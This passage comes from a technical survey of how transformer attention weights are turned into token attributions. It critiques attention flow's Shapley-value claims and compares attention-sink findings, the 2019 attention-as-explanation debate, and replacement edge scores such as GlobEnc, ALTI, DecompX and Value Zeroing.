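where $N$ is the set of all $n$ players. It is the only rule with four properties:

- The values add up to $v(N)$ (efficiency).
- Players who add the same amount to every coalition receive the same value (symmetry).
- A player who never adds anything receives zero (null player).
- The values for the sum of two games are the sums of the values for each (additivity).

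In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) argue that attention flow has these properties. Their players are the positions in one layer, such as the input tokens, and a coalition's payoff is the flow that passes through its members. They compute a single maximum flow for the whole graph and claim that each player's outflow is its Shapley value. They reason that blocking one token removes exactly that token's outflow, because tokens in the same layer aren't connected to each other. Each token would then add the same amount to every coalition, so its average contribution, which is its Shapley value, would equal its outflow.

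Metzger and colleagues reject the middle step because two tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity further up even if no edge joins them. In their counterexample, a third node draws on each of two tokens with weight 0.5, but only 0.5 can leave that node. Either token therefore adds 0.5 to the flow if it is added first and nothing if the other is already there. The two tokens are also interchangeable, so they must have equal values by symmetry, yet a maximum-flow algorithm may give one of them 0.5 and the other 0.

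Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's wording partly anticipates this counterexample, since they say that the flow "is only calculated once", and not again for each coalition. If the flow stays fixed, blocking one token doesn't change the flow through the others, and the counterexample doesn't apply. But the result is then nearly trivial, because it holds for any list of numbers. If a coalition's payoff is defined as the sum of its members' numbers, each player adds its own number to every coalition it joins, so that number is its Shapley value.

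Rollout scores also pass this test, although Ethayarajh and Jurafsky maintain that no game makes rollout scores or raw attention weights into Shapley values. They rule out attention weights by assuming that an absent token's attention goes to the remaining tokens, but they don't redistribute attention this way when they analyze attention flow. Without that redistribution, rollout scores and raw attention weights would also qualify as Shapley values.

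Metzger and colleagues propose computing a separate maximum flow for each token, as Abnar and Zuidema did, and defining a coalition's payoff as the sum of its members' separate flows. Each score is then unique and is also a Shapley value. They call this match with Shapley values trivial because it follows from how they define the payoff. But the payoff no longer describes a flow. In their counterexample, the two tokens together would have a payoff of 1.0 in a network that can carry only 0.5.

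A more demanding version would recompute the joint maximum flow for each coalition. In the three-token example, the payoffs would be as follows.

| Tokens present | Maximum flow |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.7 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.9 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.0 |

Averaging over the six orders of arrival gives Shapley values of (0.25, 0.30, 0.45). These values are unique, sum to 1.0, the total flow the network can carry, and break the tie between tokens 2 and 3. Token 2 receives 0.30 even though removing it would not change the total, because it adds flow when it arrives before the others.

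This is a reasonable way to deal with competition, but it takes a lot of computation. With 58 tokens there are about $2.9 \times 10^{17}$ coalitions, each with its own maximum-flow problem. Sampling random orders of arrival would give an estimate, though Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that the error bounds for such estimates can be loose in practice.

### The log-barrier remedy

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht raise a different objection to Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's proof. They argue that the joint flow's scores can't be Shapley values, because Shapley values are unique and the joint flow isn't. But each maximum flow defines its own game, with payoffs fixed by that flow, and its scores are the Shapley values of that game. The payoff is undefined until someone chooses a flow, which is the proof's actual problem. The objection also doesn't apply to the original method, because the value of each separate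 maximum flow is unique even when its route isn't.

Their remedy is to change the problem so that it has only one solution. In place of the total flow $|f|$ alone, they in effect maximise

$$|f| + \mu \sum_e \bigl[\log f_e + \log(c_e - f_e)\bigr],$$

where the sum runs over all edges $e$ and $\mu$ is a small positive number. The added term is a log barrier. It falls towards minus infinity as an edge becomes empty or full, which pushes the flow away from both extremes. For any given $\mu$, the new objective is strictly concave and has exactly one maximum. The total flow then falls slightly short of the true maximum, and the shortfall shrinks along with $\mu$. With the barrier in place, the upward and downward forms of the network gave identical scores. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also use the method with capacities based on gradients, but the barrier works in the same way with plain attention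 weights.

In the three-token example, the barrier gives scores of about (0.247, 0.326, 0.427) when $\mu$ is very small. This assumes that the edges from the extra source have capacity 3, the number of tokens, as Azarkhalili and Libbrecht specify.

The barrier makes the scores reproducible, but other rules would too. Megiddo's older rule makes the smallest amount leaving the source as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. *Fair Integral Network Flows* (2019) treats the version with one source, and *Discrete Decreasing Minimization, Part I* (2018) treats the version with several. *Competitive Equilibrium with Chores* (2022) cites a result that this rule picks the maximum flow with the smallest sum of squared source amounts, which makes the rule easy to apply. In the example, the rule gives every token exactly one third.

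| Calculation | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 1.0 |
| Separate maximum flows | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Joint maximum flow, possible range | 0.1–0.4 | 0–0.6 | 0.3–0.6 | 1.0 |
| Joint flow with log barrier | 0.247 | 0.326 | 0.427 | 1.0 |
| Joint flow with Megiddo's rule | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.0 |
| Shapley value with recomputed flows | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.0 |

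The barrier and Megiddo's rule each pick a single maximum flow from the same network, but the barrier ranks token 3 above token 2, while Megiddo's rule scores all the tokens equally. The attention weights give no reason to prefer either rule. The barrier steers flow towards edges that are neither empty nor full, which is mathematically convenient, but Azarkhalili and Libbrecht offer no evidence that transformers route information that way.

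They also prove that the barrier scores are Shapley values. The proof repeats Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's argument almost word for word, including the step that computes the flow once for the whole graph. The barrier removes the ambiguity in that argument, but a coalition's payoff is still the sum of its members' scores, so the Shapley property is as trivial here as it is for separate flows.

### Total flow is not the prediction

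Even a sound Shapley value only divides up the chosen payoff. Here the payoff is total flow, but people who use these scores usually want to know about the model's prediction. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge part of this mismatch, writing that total flow reflects the model's confidence but not whether its prediction is correct.

Even the claim about confidence looks doubtful. With a single readout, the maximum joint flow is always 1, because the readout's incoming weights sum to 1 and rollout already uses all of that capacity. The total is therefore the same whether the model is 99 percent sure or guessing. If the network includes every final position, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's diagram does, the total can vary, but it depends on how widely attention spreads over the positions. For example, if there is no residual connection and three final positions all draw on the same hidden state,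 at most 1 unit can reach them, because no more than that can enter the hidden state. If each position instead draws only on its own column in every layer, the total is 3. As in rollout, the classifier doesn't affect the total.

Under the null-player property, a token that adds no flow gets a score of zero. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest that if a token has some flow in one layer and none in the next, the model must already have extracted everything the token reveals about the label. But token 2 in the example can have a joint score of 0 or 0.6, depending on the order in which an algorithm tries the paths. Even if a zero were reliable, it would show only that the token adds no flow, and removing the token could still change the prediction.

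The frozen game also can't represent interactions between tokens, because a group's score is always the sum of its members' scores. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that one token's usefulness may depend on another, and they recommend Shapley values as a principled way to score groups, but their game relies on the same independence assumption as any other heat map.

Metzger and colleagues found that attention flow can give a low score to a token that changes a trained model's prediction. They used RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to classify the sentiment of short texts. The model rated "John is a good killer" as negative with 89 percent probability. Adding a smiling emoji changed the label to positive, at 59 percent. Attention flow gave "killer" the highest score of the ordinary words in both versions and gave the emoji a low score. Some individual heads sent all of their flow to the emoji,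 so averaging the heads probably hid some of its influence.

Making the prediction itself the payoff avoids the mismatch. A coalition's value is then the model's prediction when given only those tokens, and the four properties apply to the model's output. Computing these Shapley values exactly requires running the model once for every coalition, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give as the main reason to prefer attention flow. Estimating them takes much less computation, however. In Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's timings, KernelShap, which estimates Shapley values from the model's predictions on masked inputs, took 2.34 seconds on the ten-word sentence, and attention flow took 2.30 seconds.

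## What do attention weights leave out of the path?

An edge in an attention graph has a single number, the attention weight, but the network passes a vector along that edge. The weight is the proportion in which a head mixes that vector with others. It doesn't capture the vector's length or direction, what later parts of the layer do to the vector, or why the head mixes in those proportions.

### Value vectors

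Suppose a head gives two tokens weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and their value vectors are the single numbers 0 and 5. The output is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which comes entirely from the second token, but a heat map of the weights would highlight the first.

A value's direction matters as well as its size, because contributions in opposite directions can cancel. If two tokens have values of 3 and −3 and each gets a weight of 0.5, they contribute 1.5 and −1.5, so the output is 0.

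Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured how far sizes and weights diverge in BERT-base. They write a head's output at position $i$ as

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O,$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is the value vector after the matrix $W^O$ has brought it back to the size of a hidden state. They then use the length of $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$ to measure what token $j$ contributes. Their data were 992 sequences from Wikipedia, with an average of 122 tokens. The table shows the rank correlation between the weight and the length of $f(x)$, which would be −1 if the largest weights always fell on the shortest vectors.

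| Token type | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Separator (SEP), which marks the end of a passage | −0.69 |
| Classification token (CLS) | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

Heads put large weights on separators, but the vectors those weights multiply are short, so little content arrives. For ordinary tokens, the weight is almost no help in predicting the vector's length. The lengths in a head typically vary by about 22 percent around their average, and in the most variable head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Weights are therefore a noisy guide to what ordinary tokens contribute and a badly misleading one for separators.

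The transformed vectors also tended to be longer for words that were rarer in BERT's training data (rank correlation 0.75), while the weights showed almost no relation to frequency (0.06). In a German-to-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues matched source words to their translations more accurately using the lengths than using the weights. But length doesn't include direction, so the values 3 and −3 would still each count as a large contribution.

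### The residual connection and normalisation

In their 2021 paper, Kobayashi and colleagues extended this measurement to the residual connection and the normalisation step that follows it. They split each position's new vector into a part from other positions and a part from the position itself, through the residual connection or attention to itself. The share from other positions is the length of the first part divided by the sum of both lengths. The average share depends heavily on what the calculation includes.

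| Included in the calculation | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention weights and vector lengths | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, residual share fixed at one half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Vector lengths and the actual residual vector | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, after normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The share falls so far because the residual connection carries much longer vectors than the heads produce. It also varies between positions, from 1.3 to 61.3 percent in BERT-base, and between models, averaging 37 percent in a very small BERT and 15 percent in a large one. Replacing one half with a better constant would fix the average but not the errors at individual positions.

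These differences compound with depth. Over twelve layers, the route that stays at one position carries about 0.03 percent of the total under the one-half assumption, but about 8 percent if other positions supply 18.8 percent at each layer. Brunner and colleagues found a median own-token share of 10.7 percent after BERT's last layer, which is much closer to the second figure, although they used gradients and included every route by which a token's content can return to its own position.

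Layer normalisation, the version in BERT, subtracts the average of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each dimension by a learned factor. If $y$ is the sum of the contributions $y_j$, the result still splits exactly into one term per contribution:

$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \sum_j \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma \;+\; \beta.$$

Here $m$ is the average of the entries, $s$ is their standard deviation, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors. Dividing by $s(y)$ scales all the contributions equally, but the other steps change their relative sizes. For example, a contribution of (2, 2, 2) becomes (0, 0, 0) when its average is subtracted.

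The split is exact only for the input it was computed for. Removing one token changes $s(y)$, which rescales every other token's contribution. The terms therefore show what the output consists of, but not exactly how it would change if a token were removed.

### Feed-forward layers and cancelling paths

Kobayashi and colleagues left the feed-forward sublayer for future work. That sublayer can amplify, suppress or combine what attention has brought in. For example, a unit might subtract 1 from its input and return 0 if the result is negative. If two tokens each contribute 1, the unit returns 1, but if either token is missing, it returns 0. Because the output depends on both tokens being present, there is no obvious way to divide it between them, and the attention weights can't show this dependence.

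Contributions that travel along different paths can also cancel. In the three-token example, rollout adds the weights of token 1's two paths, 0.18 and 0.06. Suppose the value transformations leave the content on the first path unchanged and multiply the content on the second by −3. The contributions then sum to 0.18 − 0.18 = 0. Neither rollout nor attention flow can capture this cancellation, because an extra path never lowers a token's score in either method.

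A model's attention can be similar even when the outcomes are opposite. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a language model that had been told not to use a certain word. Where the model was most likely to fail, attention to the forbidden word in the instruction averaged 0.012 when the model avoided the word and 0.011 when it used it. Attention to "Do not" averaged 0.006 in both cases. These are averages over heads and layers, so they could hide a difference in a few important heads, but a map of average attention would not have shown which answers used the word.

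### How queries and keys set the weights

A token can also change the output by taking weight from other tokens, even when its own value adds nothing. In the first example, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on the values 0 and 5, the first token adds nothing to the output of 0.5. If we remove the first token, softmax gives the second a weight of 1, and the output rises to 5.

A token can therefore affect a head's output in two ways, by changing the values or by changing the weights. The derivative of the output $o_i$ with respect to an input $x_k$ has a term for each:

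$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial x_k} = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial v_j}{\partial x_k} \;+\; \sum_j \frac{\partial A_{ij}}{\partial x_k}\, v_j.$$

An attention graph represents only the first term, and only roughly, since it leaves out what happens to the values. The second term comes from the queries and keys. If a question word changes the readout's query so that the readout attends to a name instead of a date, the graph shows a strong edge from the name but doesn't show that the question word caused that edge.

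Attention weights can themselves carry information that later parts of a model use. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, call this a combinatorial shortcut. For instance, a model could attend to a comma in every positive review and to a full stop in every negative one. Later layers could then infer the label from which mark the model attended to, although neither mark is evidence about the film.

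More detailed graphs can share this omission. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published attribution graphs for language models. Their nodes are features, which are learned patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and their edges measure how much one feature directly contributes to another. To make these effects linear, the method holds the attention patterns fixed at the values they took on the prompt. The graphs can therefore show what content a head moved but not why it attended to that position.

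Anthropic's later work on query-key tracing addresses this gap. The query and the key are each approximately a sum of feature contributions, so their dot product, the attention score, splits into terms. Each term pairs a feature at the receiving position with a feature at the source. Pairs with large terms drew attention to the source. The final weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions, because softmax normalizes the scores together.

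### Attention sinks

Separators in BERT are an early case of an attention sink, a token that receives much attention while contributing little content. In current language models, the sink is usually the first token, often a marker for the beginning of the text. The common explanation is that softmax forces each head's weights to sum to 1, so the weight must go somewhere even when the head has no useful information to add. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) shows mathematically why a sink with a short value vector keeps the head's output small in this case. The length of a head's output can't exceed the weighted sum of the value vectors' lengths. If most of the weight falls on a very short vector, the output is small, and the residual connection passes the hidden state on nearly unchanged.

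*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) shows this in a first-layer head of the language model Gemma 7B. The head activates when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token. In the example, the first token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest.

Some evidence for the explanation comes from changing softmax. Adding 1 to its denominator lets the weights sum to less than 1, so a head can attend to nothing. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), this change reduced attention on the first token from 65 percent to 3.3 percent.

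Attention sinks carry little content, but they do carry some. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) compared five open-weight models and found that the sink's value vector was typically 0.05 to 0.30 times as long as the median one in the same head. If a sink receives 80 percent of the weight and the other vectors have the median length, it accounts for 17 to 55 percent of the summed lengths of the weighted vectors. The sink's vector also tends to point slightly away from the others. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis in which the sink encodes global information that affects the text a model generates. A sink may therefore do almost nothing in one head and something useful in another.

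Several of the omitted components help create attention sinks. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), a few early feed-forward blocks give certain tokens enormous values in a handful of dimensions, and the residual connection carries these values to later layers. Normalisation then makes the hidden states of these tokens almost identical whatever the text is, so their keys are almost identical too. Heads whose queries align with those keys attend to these tokens.

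However, enormous activations and sinks do not always occur together. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) describes a change to the value computation that suppressed the activations but kept the sinks. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that a different change, a gate on the attention output, lowered both in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Graph Tokens Sink*, studied language models that receive a network of linked documents as a series of special tokens. They found that the tokens with enormous activations did not always receive the most attention. Removing the two tokens with the most extreme activations left accuracy on one dataset at 77.0 percent, while removing two others at random lowered it to 74.4 percent. The extreme tokens in that model were always padding, which fills unused slots, so it isn't surprising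 that removing them didn't reduce accuracy.

Sinks can dominate an attention graph. Suppose that in a 12-layer decoder every later position places 65 percent of its attention weight on the first token. With the usual residual adjustment, 32.5 percent of each later position's weight goes to the first token at every layer. That weight stays there, because the causal mask lets the first position attend only to itself. Rollout then assigns the first token more than 99 percent of the readout's total score, even if its value vectors are close to zero.

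### Different weights with the same output

Brunner and colleagues proved that many sets of attention weights can produce the same output. Suppose three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2. The weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) give an output of 1, and so do (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). Brunner and colleagues call the weights "not identifiable" because someone who knew only the values and the output couldn't tell which weights the head had used.

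In an attention head, the transformed value vectors form a matrix $T$ with one row per token, and the output is $AT$, where $A$ is the matrix of attention weights. The rank of $T$ can't exceed the length of the head's value vectors, $d_v$, which is 64 in BERT-base. When the number of tokens $n$ is greater than $d_v$, at least $n - d_v$ independent changes to a row of $A$ leave the output unchanged. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 removes at most one of these. Softmax weights are all positive, and a small enough change keeps them positive. For a 128-token text in BERT-base, each row of weights can therefore change in at least 63 independent directions without affecting the head's output or the model's prediction.

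Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and call what remains effective attention. In the small example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, (0, 0.2, 0.4), which still gives an output of 1. The first token's weight drops to zero because its value is zero. Effective attention can be negative and need not sum to 1, so it can't be used directly in rollout, which requires weights that are shares of a total.

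In BERT, effective attention matched the raw weights for texts of up to 64 tokens, as the proof implies, and the two diverged as texts grew longer. Effective attention lacked the raw weights' strong peak on separators in the middle layers and their peak on punctuation in the last layers. This result comes from a different method and supports the finding from vector lengths.

The queries and keys determine one set of weights for each input, so the proof doesn't make the weights arbitrary. It does mean that the weights can't be inferred from the output, and that not every difference between two attention maps is a difference in what the model did.

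### The 2019 debate over attention as explanation

The best-known dispute about attention weights predates rollout and concerned a simpler kind of model. In that model, a recurrent network reads the words in order and updates a running state. A single attention layer then averages the resulting hidden states, using one weight per word, and the model predicts from that average. Because there is only one attention layer, there are no weights to combine across layers.

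In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) set two conditions for attention weights to count as an explanation. The weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions. They tested it on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

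The weights did poorly on the first condition. For film reviews, their rank correlation was about 0.37 with gradient scores and about 0.30 with the effect of deleting each word. Gradients and deletion generally agreed more closely with each other than either did with attention. When the researchers replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, attention's correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65.

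For the second condition, they shuffled the weights among the words and often saw little change in the prediction. For each text, they also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was almost the same. Records of patients with diabetes were an exception. Moving attention away from a few words in them changed the result, probably because those words settle the diagnosis.

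Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied a lower standard by testing only whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states entering the attention layer by their importance to the output, whatever those states contain. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the predicted class changed. Removing the state with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But with their main recurrent model, neither removal changed the class in 84 to 90 percent of test texts, depending on the dataset.

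They then removed states in order of importance until the predicted class changed. Ranking by the gradient with respect to each weight often needed fewer removals than ranking by the weights themselves. In every model with an encoder, the texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1. Value vectors help to explain this difference. If $g$ is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the attention output, the derivative with respect to weight $j$ is the dot product $g \cdot v_j$, which depends on the size and direction of the value vector $v_j$ that the weight omits.

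The results also depended on how much the encoder mixed information between words before the attention layer. Predictions changed after fewer removals when the encoder combined only neighbouring words than when it was recurrent, and after fewer still when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, the attention weights ranked the words about as well as the gradients did, or better. A recurrent encoder seems to spread the evidence over many hidden states, so removing a few of them has little effect on the prediction.

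Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed what the alternative weights show. They argued that attention weights can't be chosen freely, because the model learned to compute them together with everything else. Choosing new weights separately for each text doesn't show that any trained model would produce them. They also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only one.

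They first checked whether the tasks needed attention at all. On two news datasets, setting all the weights equal lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, by less than 0.01, so those datasets could not settle the question. They also trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies naturally. It varied considerably on one class of the diabetes data, so the alternative weights there were less remarkable.

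Next, they trained whole models to imitate the original predictions while attending differently. This worked, but the attention could not differ as much as when Jain and Wallace altered it separately for each text. Finally, they gave different sets of attention weights to a simple network that sees each word in isolation, and measured its F1 score.

| Weights supplied | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews (SST) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
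|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the imitating model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network more than the ones it learned for itself, and the imitating model's weights usually did much worse. Learned attention therefore contains information about which words matter for the task, but this doesn't show which words the original model relied on. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say that imitating models should give pause to anyone looking for the one faithful explanation of a prediction. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) concludes that people who want to know which inputs mattered should use methods designed for that purpose.

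The numbers from 2019 apply to recurrent models with one attention layer. Serrano and Smith say they did not test multi-head attention or self-attention, the kinds used in transformers. But mixing should be at least as serious a problem in a transformer, which mixes tokens again in every layer. Brunner and colleagues proved that alternative weights also exist in transformers when the text is long enough. They also cite an experiment by Pruthi and colleagues in which self-attention models learned to produce different attention patterns with little loss of accuracy.

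The search for alternative weights is harder to apply to a transformer. In a recurrent model with one attention layer, replacing the weights changes only the final average. In a transformer, replacing the weights in layer 3 changes the hidden states that layer 4 uses to compute its queries and keys, so the attention in all later layers can change too. An experimenter has to either let the attention weights in those layers change or hold them fixed, and the two choices test different things.

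## What can replace attention weights on the edges?

Several methods replace the attention weight on an edge with a number computed from the vector that travels along it. GlobEnc uses the vector's length, and ALTI uses how close the vector is to the hidden state it contributes to. Value Zeroing removes the vector and measures how much the layer's output changes. DecompX carries whole vectors through the network and converts them to numbers only at the end. Information Flow Routes uses ALTI's score to find the strongest edges and discards the rest.

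### One vector for each source token

Most of these methods start from a decomposition of the attention block, which in BERT consists of the heads, the residual connection and the normalisation step that follows them. In their 2021 paper, Kobayashi and colleagues rewrote the block's output at position $i$ as a sum with one vector for each source position $j$:

$$y_i = \sum_j T_{ij} + b_i, \qquad T_{ij} = g_i\Bigl(\sum_h A^h_{ij}\, f^h(x_j) + [i=j]\,x_i\Bigr), \qquad g_i(u) = \frac{u - m(u)}{s_i} \odot \gamma$$

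Here $f^h(x_j)$ is the transformed value vector in head $h$, and $[i=j]$ is 1 when $i=j$ and 0 otherwise, so the residual vector $x_i$ counts as part of the position's own contribution. The vector $b_i$ collects the biases, which are learned constants that belong to no particular token. The function $g_i$ is the normalisation step, split as before with the scale $s_i$ fixed at its value from this run. The vectors $T_{ij}$ and $b_i$ therefore add up exactly to the output. In models that normalise before attention, the normalisation acts on each $x_j$ before it enters the heads, and the residual vector bypasses the normalisation.

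Two of rollout's assumptions are no longer necessary. The residual vector enters at its actual size instead of a fixed weight of one half, and the heads don't need to be averaged. Each head transforms the content with its own matrices before the vectors are added, so a head that writes long vectors counts for more, and opposite vectors from two heads cancel out.

Each edge of the graph still needs a single number. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, and two tokens contribute the vectors (4, 1) and (−1, 0), which sum to the output (3, 1). The methods give the second token different amounts of credit.

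### Length as the edge score

Kobayashi and colleagues score each vector by its Euclidean length (L2 norm), the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the example, the two lengths are about 4.12 and 1, so the tokens receive shares of about 0.80 and 0.20.

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, extended this score to almost the whole layer. They pass each vector $T_{ij}$ through the second residual connection and normalisation step, then measure its length. They multiply the matrices of lengths across layers as rollout does, but don't add an identity matrix because the vectors already include the residual connection.

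GlobEnc leaves out the feed-forward sublayer's output, because the sublayer is nonlinear and its output doesn't split into one part per token. The sublayer affects the result only through the scale of the second normalisation. That scale is the same for every source at a given position, so it can change the weight of a whole row but not the ranking of the sources within it.

The second normalisation is essential to the method. Modarressi and colleagues compared the scores with gradient-based attributions on short film-review sentences. The rank correlation was 0.73 with vector lengths and residual connections but no normalisation. It fell to −0.21 with only the first normalisation and rose to 0.77 with both. In BERT, both normalisation steps have a few dimensions with extreme learned weights, and these weights tend to work in opposite directions. Modarressi and colleagues conjecture that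 including only the first step therefore exaggerates differences that the second largely removes.

### Closeness to the output

*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* gives two reasons to distrust vector length, both of which apply to GlobEnc. First, a transformer's hidden states tend to point in similar directions, but the vectors that build them vary widely in direction, especially in the lower layers. Length doesn't show which of those vectors point towards the output. Second, the L2 norm squares each entry, which gives a few large dimensions too much influence. A vector with a single entry of 10 has the same L2 norm as one with a hundred entries of 1, although the entries sum to 10 in the first and 100 in the second.

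The paper's own method, ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), measures how close each vector is to the output. It uses the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\bigl(0,\; \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_{ij}\|_1\bigr)}{\sum_k \max\bigl(0,\; \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_{ik}\|_1\bigr)}$$

In the example, the output (3, 1) has an L1 norm of 4. The vector (4, 1) is a distance of 1 from the output, so its score is 4 − 1 = 3. The vector (−1, 0) is a distance of 5 away, which would give −1, so ALTI sets its score to zero. After rescaling, the shares are 1 and 0.

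The difference $y_i - T_{ij}$ is what would remain of the output without source $j$, so the score also measures how much the output would shrink if that contribution were removed. The score rises for each entry that the contribution pushes in the output's direction, but any overshoot lowers it.

The penalty for overshooting can give an influential token a score of zero. Suppose three tokens contribute (8, 1), (−6, 0) and (1, 0), which again add up to (3, 1). The first vector is 5 away from the output, so it scores zero, as does the second. The third gets all the credit, even though removing the first would change the output to (−5, 0). ALTI is therefore least reliable where large contributions nearly cancel.

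The ALTI scores for a position are never negative and sum to 1, so ALTI can multiply its matrices across layers, as rollout does. The rows of the product should then also grow more alike with depth, but how quickly depends on how much of its own content each position keeps, which ALTI measures rather than assumes. ALTI omits the feed-forward sublayer and the classifier, so it gives the same scores for every output class. Adding the second normalisation made almost no difference, unlike in GlobEnc. In most of the paper's comparisons, replacing length with distance helped more than switching from the L2 to the L1 norm.

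### Contributions that oppose the output

The vector (−1, 0) opposes the output, and whether its score should be 0.20, zero or negative depends on what the score is for. Zero is reasonable if the aim is to find where the content of the hidden state came from. But the vector did change the hidden state, from (4, 1) to (3, 1), and a score of zero leaves this out. A score based on length reflects this change but counts it as support for the output.

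A signed score would keep both facts. Along the direction of the output, the first vector contributes 1.3 times the output and the second −0.3 times, which add up to 1. But signed scores are hard to combine across layers. The absolute values here add up to 1.6, so if every position in a 12-layer model had scores like these, the absolute weights of all paths to the readout would add up to about 280. Multiplying two negative scores also gives a positive one, although a path that opposes one hidden state and then another doesn't thereby support the prediction.

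A token can also oppose a hidden state without opposing the prediction. Suppose the classifier computes a class score by subtracting the first entry from the second. The output (3, 1) gives a score of −2, to which (4, 1) contributes −3 and (−1, 0) contributes +1. The token that contributes +1 is the only one that supports this class, yet ALTI scores it as zero. One layer isn't enough to determine the sign of a token's contribution to the prediction, because the sign depends on what the rest of the network does with the vector.

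### Carrying vectors through the network

In *DecompX*, a later method from the same group as GlobEnc, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023) postpone the conversion to numbers until after the classifier. At every layer, they split each hidden state into one vector per input token:

$$x_i^{(l)} = \sum_k x_{i \leftarrow k}^{(l)}$$

The vector $x_{i \leftarrow k}^{(l)}$ is the part of the hidden state at position $i$ that comes from input token $k$. At layer 0, each position consists entirely of its own token. In each attention sublayer, the part from token $k$ at position $i$ becomes

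$$\sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\; x_{j \leftarrow k}^{(l)}\, W^h,$$

where $W^h$ combines the head's value and output matrices. The inner sum covers every position $j$ that may hold some of token $k$'s content. The residual connection then adds the part of token $k$ that was already at position $i$.

Rollout sums over the same paths as DecompX, but it adds positive numbers instead of vectors, so only DecompX can represent paths that cancel. DecompX also tracks which part of a vector the next layer uses. For example, if the next layer uses only the second entry of the hidden state (3, 1), the vector (−1, 0) contributes nothing further, but a score based on length would still pass on the vector's 20 percent share.

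The feed-forward sublayer needs an approximation because each of its units adds up its inputs and applies a nonlinear activation function $f$. If a unit's total input is $u$, DecompX replaces $f$ with the straight line through the origin and the point $(u, f(u))$. Each token's part of the input is then multiplied by the same slope, $f(u)/u$, and the results still add up to the correct output.

DecompX divides that output among the tokens partly by convention. In the earlier example, a unit with a bias of −1 returns 1 only if two tokens are present. DecompX splits the bias between them and gives each token 0.5, although removing either one would reduce the output to 0. If one token contributes 3 to a unit without a bias and another contributes −4, the unit returns 0 and the slope is 0, so both tokens get 0, although the second token switched the unit off.

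DecompX has to divide every bias in the network among the tokens so that the scores add up to the model's output. It gives a larger share to tokens whose vectors are longer and more closely aligned with the bias or its opposite. Modarressi and colleagues found that this had little effect on how well the method ranked tokens. But it moves the zero point, so the sign of a score near zero may reflect the rule for dividing biases more than the token's role.

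The classifier is a small feed-forward network, so DecompX treats it the same way. Each token gets a positive or negative score for each class, and the scores for a class add up to its logit, the raw output before conversion to a probability. These scores can distinguish "beautiful" from "tedious" in a negative film review, which rollout cannot do. Leaving out the classifier harmed the method's token rankings more than leaving out the feed-forward sublayers did.

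### Removing a value vector

Value Zeroing recomputes the layer's output instead of dividing it up. In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023) set one token's value vector to zero in every head of a layer, run the rest of the layer as usual, and compare the new output at each position with the original. The edge score is the cosine distance between the two outputs, which is 0 if they point in the same direction and grows as the directions diverge.

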